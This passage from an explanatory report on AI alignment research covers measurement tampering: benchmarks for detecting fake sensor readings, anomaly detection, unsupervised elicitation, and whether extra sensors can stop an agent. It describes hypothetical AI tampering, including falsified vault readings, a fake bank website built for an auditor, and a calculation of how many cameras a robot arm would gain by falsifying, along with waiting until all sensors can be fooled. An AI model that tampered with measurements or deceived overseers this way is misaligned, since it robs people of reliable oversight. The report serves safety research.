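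When the prompt after training described an evaluator that couldn't be swayed, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. In six of nine training runs the model learned to use the descriptions, but in the other three it continued to agree with users. The test is also easier than ARC's problem, because the truthful answer already earned the most reward for part of the training range. In ARC's problem, people who can't detect a kind of tampering never reward a truthful report of it.

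In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. An automatic grader rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the model was trained without the labels. Even with the labels, the model scored below the 82.0% it had achieved before training on the slanted articles.

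### Looking for tampering inside the model

Another response is to examine the model's internal state as well as its answers. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four sets of test cases for this purpose in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each case includes several measurements meant to show whether an event happened. The measurements are always right in a small trusted part of the data, but in the rest they may all be positive even when the event did not happen. A detector has to tell real successes from fake ones without having seen the true answers for the untrusted cases.

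| Test cases | What the measurements should show | An example of a fake success |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a "diamond" in a list | The program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock, and falsifies the readings for shine and contents |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story makes a certain profit | The AI builds a false bank website for the auditor |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Edits made for other reasons leave the same traces |
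| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | A program that should add two numbers doubles the first, and passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

One of the detectors relies on failed tampering. If some measurements are positive and others negative, something may have tampered with only some of them. The detector learns what the model's internal states have in common in these cases, then looks for the same pattern in cases where all the measurements agree.

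This detector did best on the stories but was far from perfect. On the diamonds, four methods beat the simple baselines, though Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. On the programs, no method closed much of the gap, and the model also predicted the measurements poorly. The results are only a rough guide to real tampering because the researchers generated the fakes instead of training an AI that tampered.

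Later work found the same unevenness. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) looked for internal activity that differed from what they had recorded in a trusted setting. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked for all the models and tasks. They think the approach may be good enough when little is at stake.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that try to find a model's own sense of what is true. Some use no labels, and others use labels only for easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger. In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and the methods were less accurate when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one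 of the solutions, chosen at random. In another, the prompt asked whether political statements were true, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

The methods tended to find whatever distinction stood out most in the model, which need not be the one between true and false. This is a problem for ARC's proposal to train on easy questions, since what a person believes may stand out more than what is true. Canavan and colleagues also tested training sets in which nearly all the examples were harmless, and questions with no factual answer. No method was reliable on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The tests used models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which had to judge each statement without writing out any reasoning, so stronger models might give different results.

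### Whether more sensors would be enough

Adding sensors often helps when a state is merely unobserved, but it can fail when the AI system is able to interfere with them. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A scale under the workshop's tray would likewise reveal clips that hide one another in the image, but the arm could raise the reading by putting a piece of lead on the scale.

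Extra sensors mainly increase the work an agent must do to tamper with them. Suppose that each camera takes ten steps to falsify, that honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, and that the arm's discount factor is 0.99. By the earlier calculation, the arm will accept up to 68 steps of preparation, so it gains by falsifying six cameras but not seven. If a more capable arm needs only two steps per camera, it gains by falsifying as many as 34. Extra cameras may add no work at all if they all send their images through the same computer, because the arm then has to alter only that computer.

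A majority vote among sensors has the same weakness. The guarantee that Everitt and colleagues prove depends on a fixed limit on the number of corrupt states, and a capable agent may be able to corrupt more sensors than the designer allowed for.

Besides making tampering harder, extra sensors can help expose it. If an agent falsifies only some of them, the readings disagree, which can alert people and provide examples for training a detector like the kind Roger and colleagues built. But an agent that can predict these consequences has reason to wait until it can falsify all the sensors.

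Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. They also object to people having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. For an arm bolted to a bench, seven cameras on separate cables may well be enough. But the designer would have to check this again whenever the arm improved, and the answer depends on how many steps the arm needs to falsify a camera's reading, which the arm may estimate more accurately than the designer.
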